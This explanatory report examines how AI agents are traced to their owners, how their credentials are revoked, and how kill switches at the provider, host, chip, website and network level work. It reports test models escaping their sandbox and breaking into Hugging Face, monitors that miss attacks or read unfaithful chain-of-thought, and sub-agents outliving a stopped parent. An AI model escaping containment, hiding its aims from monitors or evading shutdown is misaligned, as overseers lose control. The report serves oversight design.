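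The owner would be less anonymous in practice than the table suggests. Her agent uses the same address everywhere, so the wholesaler and the carrier could combine their records of it. An agent's behaviour can also reveal its owner, and here the delivery address for the plywood would do so immediately.

### Where the trace stops short

The ministry and the Center report to different parts of the government but belong to the same state, and He et al. acknowledge that China's authorities can lawfully compel both. No technical safeguard blocks an improper request with the right authorisation, so the protection depends on officials following the law. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace, because that would require both halves of the secret. The system does not notify the owner when someone traces her.

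The trace also cannot distinguish the sub-agent that booked the vans from its parent, because sub-agents that use their parent's connector share their parent's key. The florist would still know whom to sue, since both agents belong to the workshop's owner.

A straw principal defeats the trace more thoroughly. This is a real person whose identity someone else has bought, borrowed or stolen to register an agent. Suppose a fraudster pays a student to pass the face check and then link the fraudster's agents to the student's identifier. Every signature is genuine, but the trace leads to the student, who may know nothing about the fraud and have no money. He et al. expect a black market in such bindings, like those that other real-name systems have produced.

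Checking identity once makes this cheaper. The student passes the face check once and can then link any number of agents, with one short step for each. The Center can see that the agents share a reference number, but the carrier cannot, so one student's 10,000 agents would look to the carrier like 10,000 customers. If the carrier banned one, the fraudster could link another. A personhood credential would let the carrier count them as one person, but it would not reveal who had paid the student.

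Registration is also voluntary, so someone who plans to cause harm can leave an agent unregistered and use services that don't require proof, such as the carrier's current booking page. Registration becomes less voluntary as more services require the credential.

Even when the agent's owner is honest and registered, the florist cannot trace the agent herself and depends on officials to act for her. He and colleagues defend this restriction, arguing that any way for private parties to learn an owner's name would also be open to the companies they want to exclude. They count negligence and breach of contract among the harms that tracing should remedy, but they also cite civil disputes as an example of how tracing might creep beyond serious crime. Narrow rules on tracing would leave the florist without compensation, while rules broad enough to cover her claim would also allow a great many other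 requests.

A florist in another country would have an even harder time, because no agreements exist for recognising agent identities across borders. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's legal standards. They predict that this will split the agent economy between countries with strong courts and those without.

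### What China has launched so far

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built and would open to the public in the third quarter. It is unclear whether it did, and reports on two other Chinese agent-identity services that opened around the start of October do not mention the system.

The July paper contains no measurements from use. It lists what a later version should report, including the number of agents, the cases of misuse and how often authorities used the trace. Some of these figures may appear only as ranges, or not at all, because they are government data. The paper also rules out in advance treating a low number of traces as a success, since it could mean that few people were using the system.

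The ministry's identity service for people is much further along. *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (Guan, 2026) reports that 40 million people had registered by July 2026 and that the service had carried out 280 million identity checks. These figures cover people logging in to apps and websites, so they don't indicate how many will register agents.

Government policy on agents supports identity systems in general but doesn't choose this one. In May 2026, three government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents, which propose exploring a registration platform to manage agents' digital identities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduced the Opinions to the press.

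National standards followed in June. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes them as seven guiding technical documents, partly intended to fix weak traceability and identity management. The topics they cover include identity codes for agents. *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (Wang and Xia, 2026) reports that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes by late July. A unique code helps link an action to an agent, but it does not determine whether anyone can find the person behind the code, or under what conditions.

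Several organisations are now building such services in parallel:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has opened a trial network to outside users. It registers agents and checks their identities, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.
- CNNIC, which issues addresses in the system that He and colleagues describe, has also launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) explains that it relies on domain names, certificates from two authorities and a public log that nobody can alter.

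The newest rules, which cover digital identity more broadly, were issued by eleven government bodies in November 2026 in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026) and take effect on 1 March 2027. Registration is voluntary, and the police verify individuals. Article 34 encourages the use of these identities for agents. The rules also restrict services from unnecessarily linking a person's identifier to their other account data. But they contain no procedure for tracing an identifier to a person, and they do not specify who may order a trace or on what grounds.

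### The case against escrow

Hal Abelson and other cryptographers and security researchers set out the classic case against escrow in reports from 1997 and 2015. They opposed proposals to give governments access to encrypted messages, for instance through spare keys that a trusted party would keep. Identity escrow exposes less, because it reveals who was behind an agent rather than the contents of private messages. But once a legal authority has a name, it can combine that name with the records that services keep of the agent's calls. For their own identity escrow system, He and colleagues accept that the objections apply and reply to three of them.

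One objection is that a store of keys or names attracts attackers. He et al. answer that their system has no single store to steal, because each database is useless for tracing without the other. This split protects well against the theft of one database or a single corrupt official. But someone who copied both databases could match them by reference number, and a legal authority that kept its trace results would gradually build up the combined list that the design is meant to avoid. All of an owner's agents also share one reference number, so an authority that has traced one agent could ask the Center for the rest.

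Abelson and colleagues also warned that the complexity of access systems creates security flaws. The system designed by He and colleagues separates two institutions and adds no new cryptography, which they present as only a partial answer. It still needs a connector on every principal's machine, checks at every participating service and a secure exchange between the Center and the ministry. Independent researchers cannot look for flaws in a closed system, so the public has to take the operators' word that no name reaches the Center.

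He and colleagues do not claim to answer the objection that a tracing system makes tracing normal and is hard to remove once it exists. They argue that some form of tracing is unavoidable, because without it the owners of harmful agents would have immunity. They add that no major country allows untraceable financial or contractual activity on a large scale.

How convincing this is depends on what escrow would replace. Companies that sell identity systems for agents already tie every agent to a known person or firm, and a state can often compel them to hand over the name. Escrow would take names away from those companies and give the state little new power. But if it were added to a booking page that asks for no identity, it would create a new power to trace agents.

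The Center can also use the register to cut off a principal's agents, without learning the principal's name, when an authorised government agency requests it. The proposal calls this a "pseudonymous kill switch", although it cancels credentials and does not stop any program. It does not settle which agencies may make the request or how a principal could appeal.

To keep both powers in check, they propose an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on how often authorities use them. They say the system still needs an oversight body that could demand both agencies' logs. They also set a condition for using escrow, but leave open whether China's courts restrain the tracing authority well enough to meet it.

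## Withdrawing permissions: how revocation works and how long it takes

Cancelling an agent's credential has no effect until news of the cancellation reaches the services that accept it. Suppose the carrier now requires a credential for every booking, and the workshop's hosting company issues one to each agent it runs. The hosting company can cancel the sub-agent's credential in a second, but the carrier may keep accepting it for hours because the credential itself hasn't changed.

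A service can find out whether a credential has been revoked by checking a published list, asking the issuer, or waiting for the issuer to send a notice. Alternatively, the issuer can use credentials that expire quickly unless it renews them.

### What makes up the exposure window

The exposure window, which ends only when no service accepts the agent's credentials, is the sum of four delays. If the sub-agent starts overbooking at 9:00 on Monday, the delays might look like this:

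| Delay | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At noon, the carrier's staff notice that one customer has taken every van | 3 hours |
| Decision | The hosting company checks its logs, reaches the workshop's owner and cancels the credential at 13:00 | 1 hour |
| Publication | The hosting company puts the cancellation in its next list, at 13:10 | 10 minutes |
| Old answers | The carrier fetched the previous list at 13:05 and keeps each copy for an hour, so it accepts bookings until 14:05 | 55 minutes |

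The window is 5 hours and 5 minutes. The method of revocation affects only the last two delays, so even an instant method would have left a window of four hours.

Software can shorten the time it takes to detect a misbehaving agent and decide to cut it off. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which a gateway (a program that checks agents' requests before they reach a tool) planted a fake credential as bait and cut off any agent that used it. The gateway cut off three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait, and refused their 58 later requests. In another run, it cut off a legitimate agent that had tried the bait despite holding a valid key.

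The test had no publication delay, because the same gateway detected the misuse and enforced the decision. On an open network, the carrier might spot the misuse, but the wholesaler would still have to hear about it.

### Published lists

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, adopted a compact kind of list as a full standard in May 2025. As Longley, Sporny and Steele explain in *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2025), each credential corresponds to a single bit:

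1. When the hosting company issues a credential, it picks a random position in its list, such as 40,213. It writes this position and the list's web address into the credential.
2. Every bit starts at 0. To cancel the credential, the hosting company changes bit 40,213 to 1, then compresses, signs and publishes the list.
3. When the agent tries to book a van, the carrier fetches the list or uses a stored copy. It checks the signature, reads bit 40,213 and refuses the booking if the bit is 1.

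A list has at least 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, and compresses to a few hundred bytes if the issuer has cancelled only a handful of credentials. An issuer with 10 million agents would need 77 lists of this size.

The standard also lets an issuer suspend a credential and restore it later, whereas revocation is permanent. Suspension could shorten the decision delay, since the hosting company could suspend the sub-agent's credential at noon and investigate afterwards.

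Lists reveal little to the issuer. The hosting company can see that the carrier fetched a list but not which agent it was checking, and it may not see the fetch at all if the carrier gets the list from an independent distribution network. The protection depends on how many customers the host has. If it has 300, each agent is hidden among 300, however long the list is. A dishonest issuer could also give every credential its own list, so that each fetch would reveal which agent the carrier was checking.

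The carrier can keep reading bit 40,213 after the booking and see when the workshop's credential changes status, which it doesn't need to know. To limit this, Longley and colleagues suggest reissuing credentials every few months with a new position.

The position also identifies the credential, so if an agent disclosed it to every service, they could link the agent's activity even when the credential is otherwise anonymous. A system that uses a fresh proof for every call, as China's does, still needs another way to show that the issuer has not revoked the underlying credential.

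If the carrier's software cannot fetch the list, the standard requires it to report an error. The carrier then has to decide whether to accept the booking. If it accepts without completing the check (failing open), it can let a cancelled agent through. If it refuses (failing closed), it turns away honest customers whenever the issuer's server is down. The carrier can postpone this choice by using a stored copy of the list, but it will miss any cancellations made since it fetched that copy.

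### Asking the issuer every time

With a live query, the carrier sends the token to the issuer at each booking to check whether it is still valid. OAuth has had a standard for such queries since 2015. The carrier can rely on an old answer only if it has chosen to store it.

The query adds a network trip to every request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay acceptable in most cases, because network access is now so common.

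Privacy and load are stronger objections. The issuer learns which services each agent uses and when, so the hosting company would have a record of every delivery the workshop arranges. The issuer also has to answer a query for every call its agents make, so 10 million agents making two calls a second each would generate 20 million queries a second.

### The precedent of web certificates

Web browsers have already tried live queries on a large scale. A certificate authority can revoke a website's certificate, for example after someone steals the site's private key. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the authority whether it has revoked a certificate.

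Browsers generally failed open, meaning they loaded the page even if the OCSP query got no answer. A missing answer usually meant a network fault, and refusing to load the page would have blocked many honest sites. But an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to impersonate a website can often block the OCSP query too, so the check was least reliable against the attacks it was most needed to stop.

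Engineers tried to fix this with stapling, in which the website fetches a recent signed answer and sends it with its certificate. Heise online's *Schedule published* reports that the method did not catch on with browser makers. A stricter version, Must-Staple, marked the certificate so that browsers would refuse it without a stapled answer. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* scheduled all requests for this marking to fail from 7 May 2025.

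Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each query showed the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a government could have compelled the authority to collect this information. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak.

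The 10 million agents would generate roughly 140 times as many queries. Their issuers would also learn more than OCSP revealed, because an agent's calls include orders and payments as well as page visits.

Let's Encrypt now relies on published lists of revoked certificates. Browser makers can collect such lists from every certificate authority and send a compact version to their users, but no comparable company does this for services like the wholesaler and the carrier.

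Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set shared rules, voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. De Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt planned to start issuing 45-day certificates in May 2026.

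Without a status check, a 47-day certificate would remain usable for an average of 23.5 days after revocation. That is far too long for an agent that can fill a carrier's calendar in a morning, though it may be tolerable for a website that keeps the same address for years.

### Pushed notices

With pushed notices, the issuer contacts the services instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation has two standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how organisations exchange security notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about changes to a login session, including its cancellation. The hosting company could use them as follows:

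1. The carrier registers with the hosting company in advance to receive notices.
2. When the hosting company cancels the sub-agent's session, it signs a notice and sends it to the carrier's receiver. Alternatively, the receiver can poll, which means asking at regular intervals whether there are new notices.
3. The receiver checks the signature, stores the notice and acknowledges it.
4. The receiver passes the cancellation to every gateway that handles the carrier's bookings.

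If the carrier asks only for notices about its own customers, the hosting company learns who those customers are. The carrier can avoid this by asking for all notices, but then it learns about cancellations of agents it has never dealt with. The hosting company doesn't see each booking in either case.

The carrier can't tell a lost notice from no news, so it will fail open without realising. The February 2026 draft of an OpenID Foundation profile for making CAEP systems work together partly addresses this by requiring the sender to issue a test notice whenever the receiver requests one. If the test notice doesn't arrive, the carrier can refuse bookings until the connection recovers.

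The Foundation approved SSF and CAEP as final standards on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. Companies first tested their products against the final versions the following month. The profile is still unfinished. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the profile's final review began in July 2026, but the working group decided in September to revise the text and restart the review.

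Registration is the main obstacle on an open network. The carrier cannot receive a notice from a hosting company it has never heard of, and the hosting company does not know every site its agents might visit.

### When a notice arrives but changes nothing

An acknowledgement shows only that the notice has reached the receiver. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) used 16 rented servers to test what can happen after that. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent CAEP notices to two receivers. Each receiver passed them on to four gateways, which controlled access to files and a database.

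The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so delivery appeared to succeed. But its four gateways kept accepting the cancelled session, and 112 of 225 test calls created files or database records. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 after the researchers rebuilt the network on new servers. When the connection worked, the gateways refused every call.

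The number is 112 because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the cut-off gateways. It shows how much damage one broken connection can do, but not how often connections break.

Liu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Across 20 runs in which the gateways enforced the cancellation, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the fault, it made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed files or data.

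Polling does not automatically repair a failed push, because the sender will not offer a pushed notice again once the receiver has acknowledged it. Liu and colleagues instead recommend that every gateway return a receipt when it starts refusing the credential, and that someone separately check that no further actions took effect.

The carrier could collect receipts from its own gateways. This would be much harder for the hosting company, which would need receipts from gateways inside companies it doesn't control. The researchers' method also certifies only a fixed set of known gateways, and an issuer on an open network can't list every gateway.

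### Tokens that lapse unless renewed

With short-lived tokens, the carrier checks only the signature and the expiry time, so it does not need to contact anyone. The hosting company gives the agent a token that lasts, say, five minutes, and the agent asks for another before it runs out. To cut off the agent, the hosting company refuses the next renewal.

The hosting company learns that the agent is still running but not which services it visits. The method fails closed. If the company's server is down for more than five minutes, the tokens lapse and every service refuses all of its customers' agents, including those that have done nothing wrong. With 24-hour tokens, most agents would keep working through a short outage.

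OAuth access tokens typically last 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). OAuth already supports expiry and renewal, so an issuer can adopt shorter-lived tokens without waiting for a new standard.

The right token lifetime depends on how many renewals the issuer can handle. If the 10 million agents in the earlier example spread their renewals evenly, 24-hour tokens require 10,000,000 ÷ 86,400, or about 116 renewals a second. 5-minute tokens require 10,000,000 ÷ 300, or about 33,300 a second.

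If services don't check for cancellation, a cancelled token works until it expires. Cancellation is equally likely at any point in a token's life, so on average half of that life remains. The table compares this delay with the delays when services fetch a list of cancelled tokens every hour and when they use live queries.

| Method | Load on the issuer | Average time until refusal | Calls in that time |
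|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour token | 116 renewals a second | 12 hours | 86,400 |
| Hourly list | About 2,100 fetches a second | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| 5-minute token | 33,300 renewals a second | 150 seconds | 300 |
| Live query | 20 million queries a second | Almost none | At most a few |

The figure for lists assumes that 100,000 services each fetch all 77 lists every hour. This load depends on the number of services, so it would stay the same if the agents made ten times as many calls.

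A 5-minute token allows 1/288 as many calls after cancellation as a 24-hour token, but requires 288 times as many renewals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the other delays. In Monday's timeline, detection and decision took four hours, so the average window would be 16 hours with a 24-hour token and just over four with a 5-minute token. Live queries would save another two and a half minutes but put 600 times the load on the issuer. They make more sense where software detects misuse within a minute, because a 5-minute token would then account for most of the window.

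Measurements support the rule that the average delay is half the interval between checks. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a program that approved agents' actions checked for cancellations every five seconds. After a cancellation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to start refusing requests. In all 1,000 test cases where the researchers cut its connection to the revocation service, the program refused requests once its stored answer expired.

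### Limiting calls instead of time

If a token is limited only by time, a faster agent can do more harm before it expires. The expected number of calls after cancellation is the agent's call rate multiplied by the time left on the token. A 5-minute token has 2.5 minutes left on average, so a hijacked agent that speeds up from two calls a second to 100 could make 15,000 calls instead of 300.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes tokens that run out after a fixed number of calls. The agent must then ask the issuer for more calls, and the issuer refuses if it has cancelled the permission. After a cancellation, the agent can make only the calls left on its token, however fast it works.

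Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time and had its permission cancelled at the start. A token lasting 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, periodic checks allowed 2,400, and a pushed revocation notice that took five units to arrive allowed 500. A token limited to 50 calls allowed only 50. Call-limited tokens lost this advantage in a simulation of slower agents at a bank, where they allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls, compared with 29.9 for time-limited tokens.

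Each of the 10 million agents makes 600 calls in five minutes, so 600-call tokens would need the same 33,300 renewals a second as 5-minute tokens. The workshop would notice no difference unless its agent started making calls faster.

On an open network, someone also has to count the calls made with a token. The wholesaler and the carrier would each see only their own calls, so they would have to share a running total or trust the host to keep one. A token that only one service accepts avoids this problem. Parakhin also points out that an attacker could use the remaining calls for whatever does the most damage. So for a payment token, a limit on the total amount would matter more than a limit on calls.

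### How delegation lengthens the window

An agent that can delegate its authority may be able to extend it after the issuer stops renewing the agent's token. Suppose each agent, just before its own token expires, can sign a new one for another agent, valid for the full lifetime *T*. The first agent's token lasts until *T*, the second agent's until 2*T* and the third agent's until 3*T*. A chain of *d* tokens can therefore last *d* × *T*.

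A chain of five tokens could last five days after the owner cancelled the first if each token lasts 24 hours, or 25 minutes if each lasts 5 minutes. If nothing limits the length of the chain, the authority can continue indefinitely, however short-lived the tokens are.

The remedy is to forbid any token from expiring later than the one it came from. The whole chain then ends by *T*, however many agents it contains. If the sub-agent sends every grant in the chain, the carrier can enforce this rule itself by comparing the expiry times. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an individual IETF draft, includes this rule and a counter that records how many times an agent has passed on the authority.

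Even with this rule, sub-agents can keep running after their parent is stopped. Deochake gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens. If the operator shuts down the assistant, the sub-agents can keep changing the code until their tokens expire.

Deochake's solution is a heartbeat, a short signed message that the parent produces every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request, and the service checks it against the parent's public key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. If the parent stops, its heartbeats stop, and services refuse all its sub-agents within 40 seconds. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, the whole hierarchy lost access within the predicted time.

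Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, assuming OAuth tokens last an hour. Compared with 5-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Heartbeats also fail closed, so a service can't distinguish a network fault between a parent and its sub-agents from a shutdown. Someone who stole the parent's heartbeat key could keep the sub-agents running, and the operator would then have to tell each service to stop accepting that key.

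With heartbeats, even if the workshop's stop button halted only the purchasing agent, the carrier would start refusing the sub-agent within 40 seconds. This would work only if the carrier required heartbeats and already had the purchasing agent's public key.

### Cancelling one source of authority

Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that retiring an agent should also remove the identities and permissions of its sub-agents. This is simple when each sub-agent has one parent, but harder when several principals share an agent.

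Suppose the workshop and a neighbouring upholsterer use the same delivery agent. If the workshop withdraws its permission, the agent should still be able to book vans for the upholsterer. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes cancelling a particular delegation, such as the one from the workshop to the delivery agent, instead of the agent's whole credential. The agent stays active as long as it has another valid source of authority.

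The system has to consider simultaneous cancellations together. If the workshop and the upholsterer both withdraw, the agent has no authority left, but it can stay active if the system considers each withdrawal separately, because the other party's permission still appears valid.

The agent also must not use the upholsterer's authority to finish the workshop's jobs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows a job to continue only if the system explicitly reassigns it to someone whose permission is sufficient on its own. Without this rule, the delivery agent could keep booking vans for the workshop because its credential is still valid.

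### What revocation cannot undo

A service might not check the agent's token again after accepting a request. Zhou and Zhang note that stopping a submitted request requires cooperation from the service carrying it out.

In a small test suite by Zhu and Wang, an action that an agent had already scheduled still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that only withdrew the authority behind it. The action failed in the two runs that also placed a block at the service to reject anything that relied on the old authority. If a service offers neither such a block nor a way to check on pending work, the owner cannot tell whether everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang would report that result as indeterminate, even if there had been no sign of activity for a long time.

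After revocation, the payment service can refuse the agent's next transfer, but recovering a completed one requires a refund, a dispute procedure or a court. If a fraudster has already withdrawn the money, it may be impossible to recover.

Revocation also cannot retrieve information. As Parakhin observes, an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after losing access to the database. The host can delete its own copy, but not copies that the agent has sent elsewhere. If those copies include passwords or tokens for other services, each service has to cancel them separately.

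Some keys have no issuer who can cancel them. If the workshop's agent holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the payment network will accept any transfer with a valid signature from that key. If someone steals a copy of the key, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

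## Stopping a running agent: kill switches at the provider, the host, the chip and the network

Cancelling the sub-agent's tokens would leave it running, and the workshop would keep paying for its calls to the model. To stop it, someone has to cut off its access to the model, shut down the harness, or disable the hardware or network they depend on.

The host can stop a single agent if it is willing to. A switch in the chips or on the network could work even if the host refused to cooperate, but it would also stop a great deal of unrelated activity.

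### At the model provider

A model provider can suspend one customer's account or stop inference (the computation that produces a model's replies) for everyone. Suspending the workshop's account would stop both of its agents at their next call to the model, probably within seconds, though a booking already in the queue could still go through.

Withdrawing a model from every customer is a bigger operation, but a government may allow little time for it. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* reports, second-hand, that the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take its newest AI offline.

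An operator can get around a suspension by switching the harness to another provider's model or an open-weight one, or by opening several accounts in advance.

The provider also has to decide to use the switch, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was late in doing so. In July, models that it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June in the same kind of test. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

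OpenAI then changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe the new procedure:

1. An automated monitor reads the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works, along with its tool calls. It looks for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards.
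2. When the monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment immediately.
4. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, a run no longer continues just because nobody is sure it is dangerous. The staff who responded in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm. If it had counted as severe, they should have paused the test two weeks before the break-in.

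The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour between detection and a pause. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 7,200 calls in that time. People also still have to decide whether to pause. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and the company eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. It is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of workload.

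The procedure depends on the monitor raising the alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company tuned its monitoring during the investigation to recognise the behaviour in this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for other kinds of incident.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can also miss the model's real aims. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

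Anthropic's monitoring has had mixed results in tests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

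Close monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI now requires monitoring of every token in its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power.

OpenAI wrote the pause rule for its own training runs and evaluations, so the rule would not cover the workshop's agent. A monitor for deception and sabotage might also fail to flag a sub-agent that has only misread a web page.

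### At the host

A host can stop the harness like any other program, usually within seconds. That may not be enough, because servers often restart stopped programs automatically, and a sub-agent may be running on another machine. Several companies now sell what they call kill switches for AI agents, but these products stop different things.

Okta, which sells login and access management, describes its kill switch as a manual procedure, though strictly speaking it is a form of revocation. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately.

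Okta plans to add automatic triggers but does not offer them yet. Customers who want a fast response have to set up their own monitoring alerts and have someone ready to carry out the steps.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, puts its kill switch in a model proxy, a gateway that passes an agent's requests on to a model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that one policy on the proxy flags risky behaviour, such as leaking personal data. A person reviews the flag and can quarantine the agent, after which a second policy refuses any request that carries the agent's identity. An operator can also stop a single request, a session or, in an emergency, everything a customer runs, and can reverse each of these stops.

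The feature works only on gateways that a company manages itself. Before the company can use it, every agent needs its own identity and an administrator has to add both policies to each proxy. According to the documentation, a quarantined agent is blocked only at proxies that have the kill switch policy, although MuleSoft's announcement describes it as blocked at every proxy. The kill switch would not stop an agent with a direct connection to a model.

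The reviewer also needs to be paying attention, because by default the detection policy waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same problem with the same agent.

The security company CrowdStrike stops the program itself. In September 2026, a representative told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least in the form customers might expect, but by November it had announced one. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the switch uses the company's sensor, a program that customers install on their machines, to terminate an agent and prevent it from running again anywhere in the organisation. This stops automatic restarts, but only on machines that have the sensor. SiliconANGLE reports that administrators can also list the agents allowed on a managed computer and block all others.

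ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes something closer to a cost control. A badly configured trigger can start an agent on the same record five or more times a day, and the customer pays for each run. The kill switch detects and stops these repeated runs. A similar check on bookings could have caught the workshop's sub-agent early.

| Product | What it stops | What can carry on |
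|---|---|---|
| Okta | The issue of new tokens to the agent | The agent's program; existing tokens, unless someone revokes them |
| MuleSoft | The agent's requests to models through protected proxies | The agent's program; calls to a model by another route |
| CrowdStrike | The agent's program, including later attempts to run it | Agents on machines without the sensor |
| ServiceNow | Repeated runs on the same record | Agents that misbehave in any other way |

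The workshop's hosting company could have stopped both agents with a tool like CrowdStrike's. The carrier could not have used any of the four tools, because they work only for an organisation that already manages the agent, its tokens or its machine.

### At the chip

Large AI models run on specialised chips, so a switch built into the chips could stop a model even if the host would not. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need an "operating licence" to run. According to Axios, a chip without a valid licence would stop working, depriving an AI system of computing power. Whoever issued the licences, whether a government or a manufacturer, would control the switch.

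How quickly a chip could be stopped would depend on how often it had to renew its licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a chip refused renewal would keep running for another 15 days on average. As with short-lived tokens, shorter licences would allow faster shutdown, but an outage at the issuer could shut down every data centre that relied on it.

A chip switch could not stop only the workshop's agent, because a chip in the model provider's data centre may serve many customers at once. It would also miss small models that run on ordinary office computers and chips sold before the mechanism existed.

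CNAS acknowledged that versions of the technology already in use would need hardening against sophisticated tampering. It also said that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Otherwise, an operator could buy chips without it.

US lawmakers have since taken up the easier task of tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to verify their location. This could expose smuggling but would not stop a chip from running. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile actors could exploit them.

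### At the website

The carrier cannot switch off the model, the harness or the chip, but it controls its own booking page, which the agent has to read.

Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, tested whether a website could stop a malicious agent with text on its pages. Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and the text is meant to make the agent's model recognise its task as harmful and stop. Their method, AutoGuard, uses one AI model to write the text and another to judge whether it stopped a test agent. After repeated failures, the first model revises the text. The test agents tried to collect personal data, write divisive comments or look for security flaws on mock websites.

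In the 2025 tests, AutoGuard succeeded more than 80% of the time against agents built on models such as GPT-4o and about 90% against GPT-5. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know the text was there.

A later version of the study, which used newer models and eight kinds of harmful task, had less encouraging results. AutoGuard stopped 47% of runs on average, counting only those in which the agent had not already refused on its own. The rate reached 98% for one combination of model and agent but fell to 16% for agents instructed to ignore such signals. A malicious operator who knew about the method could easily add those instructions.

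The text also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. One model completed 79% of its harmless tasks on ordinary pages, but only 22% on pages with AutoGuard's text. With two simpler kinds of text, it completed fewer than 2%. Lee and Park therefore suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms.

If the carrier put such text on its booking page, the text might stop the sub-agent as soon as the agent read it, but it would probably also stop other customers' agents from making ordinary bookings. The effect lasts only for that task, and the operator can restart the agent with different instructions. Lee and Park regard the method as a stopgap until websites have a secure, standard way to set limits that agents must follow.

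### Across the whole internet

No single provider or host could stop an AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the US government could do alone and at short notice if such a system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. The review, for the RAND research institute, considers an internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI tools.

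The internet has no master switch. It consists of roughly 200,000 networks that announce to each other the addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone networks all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would need to control most of those backbone networks at the same moment, and many belong to foreign companies.

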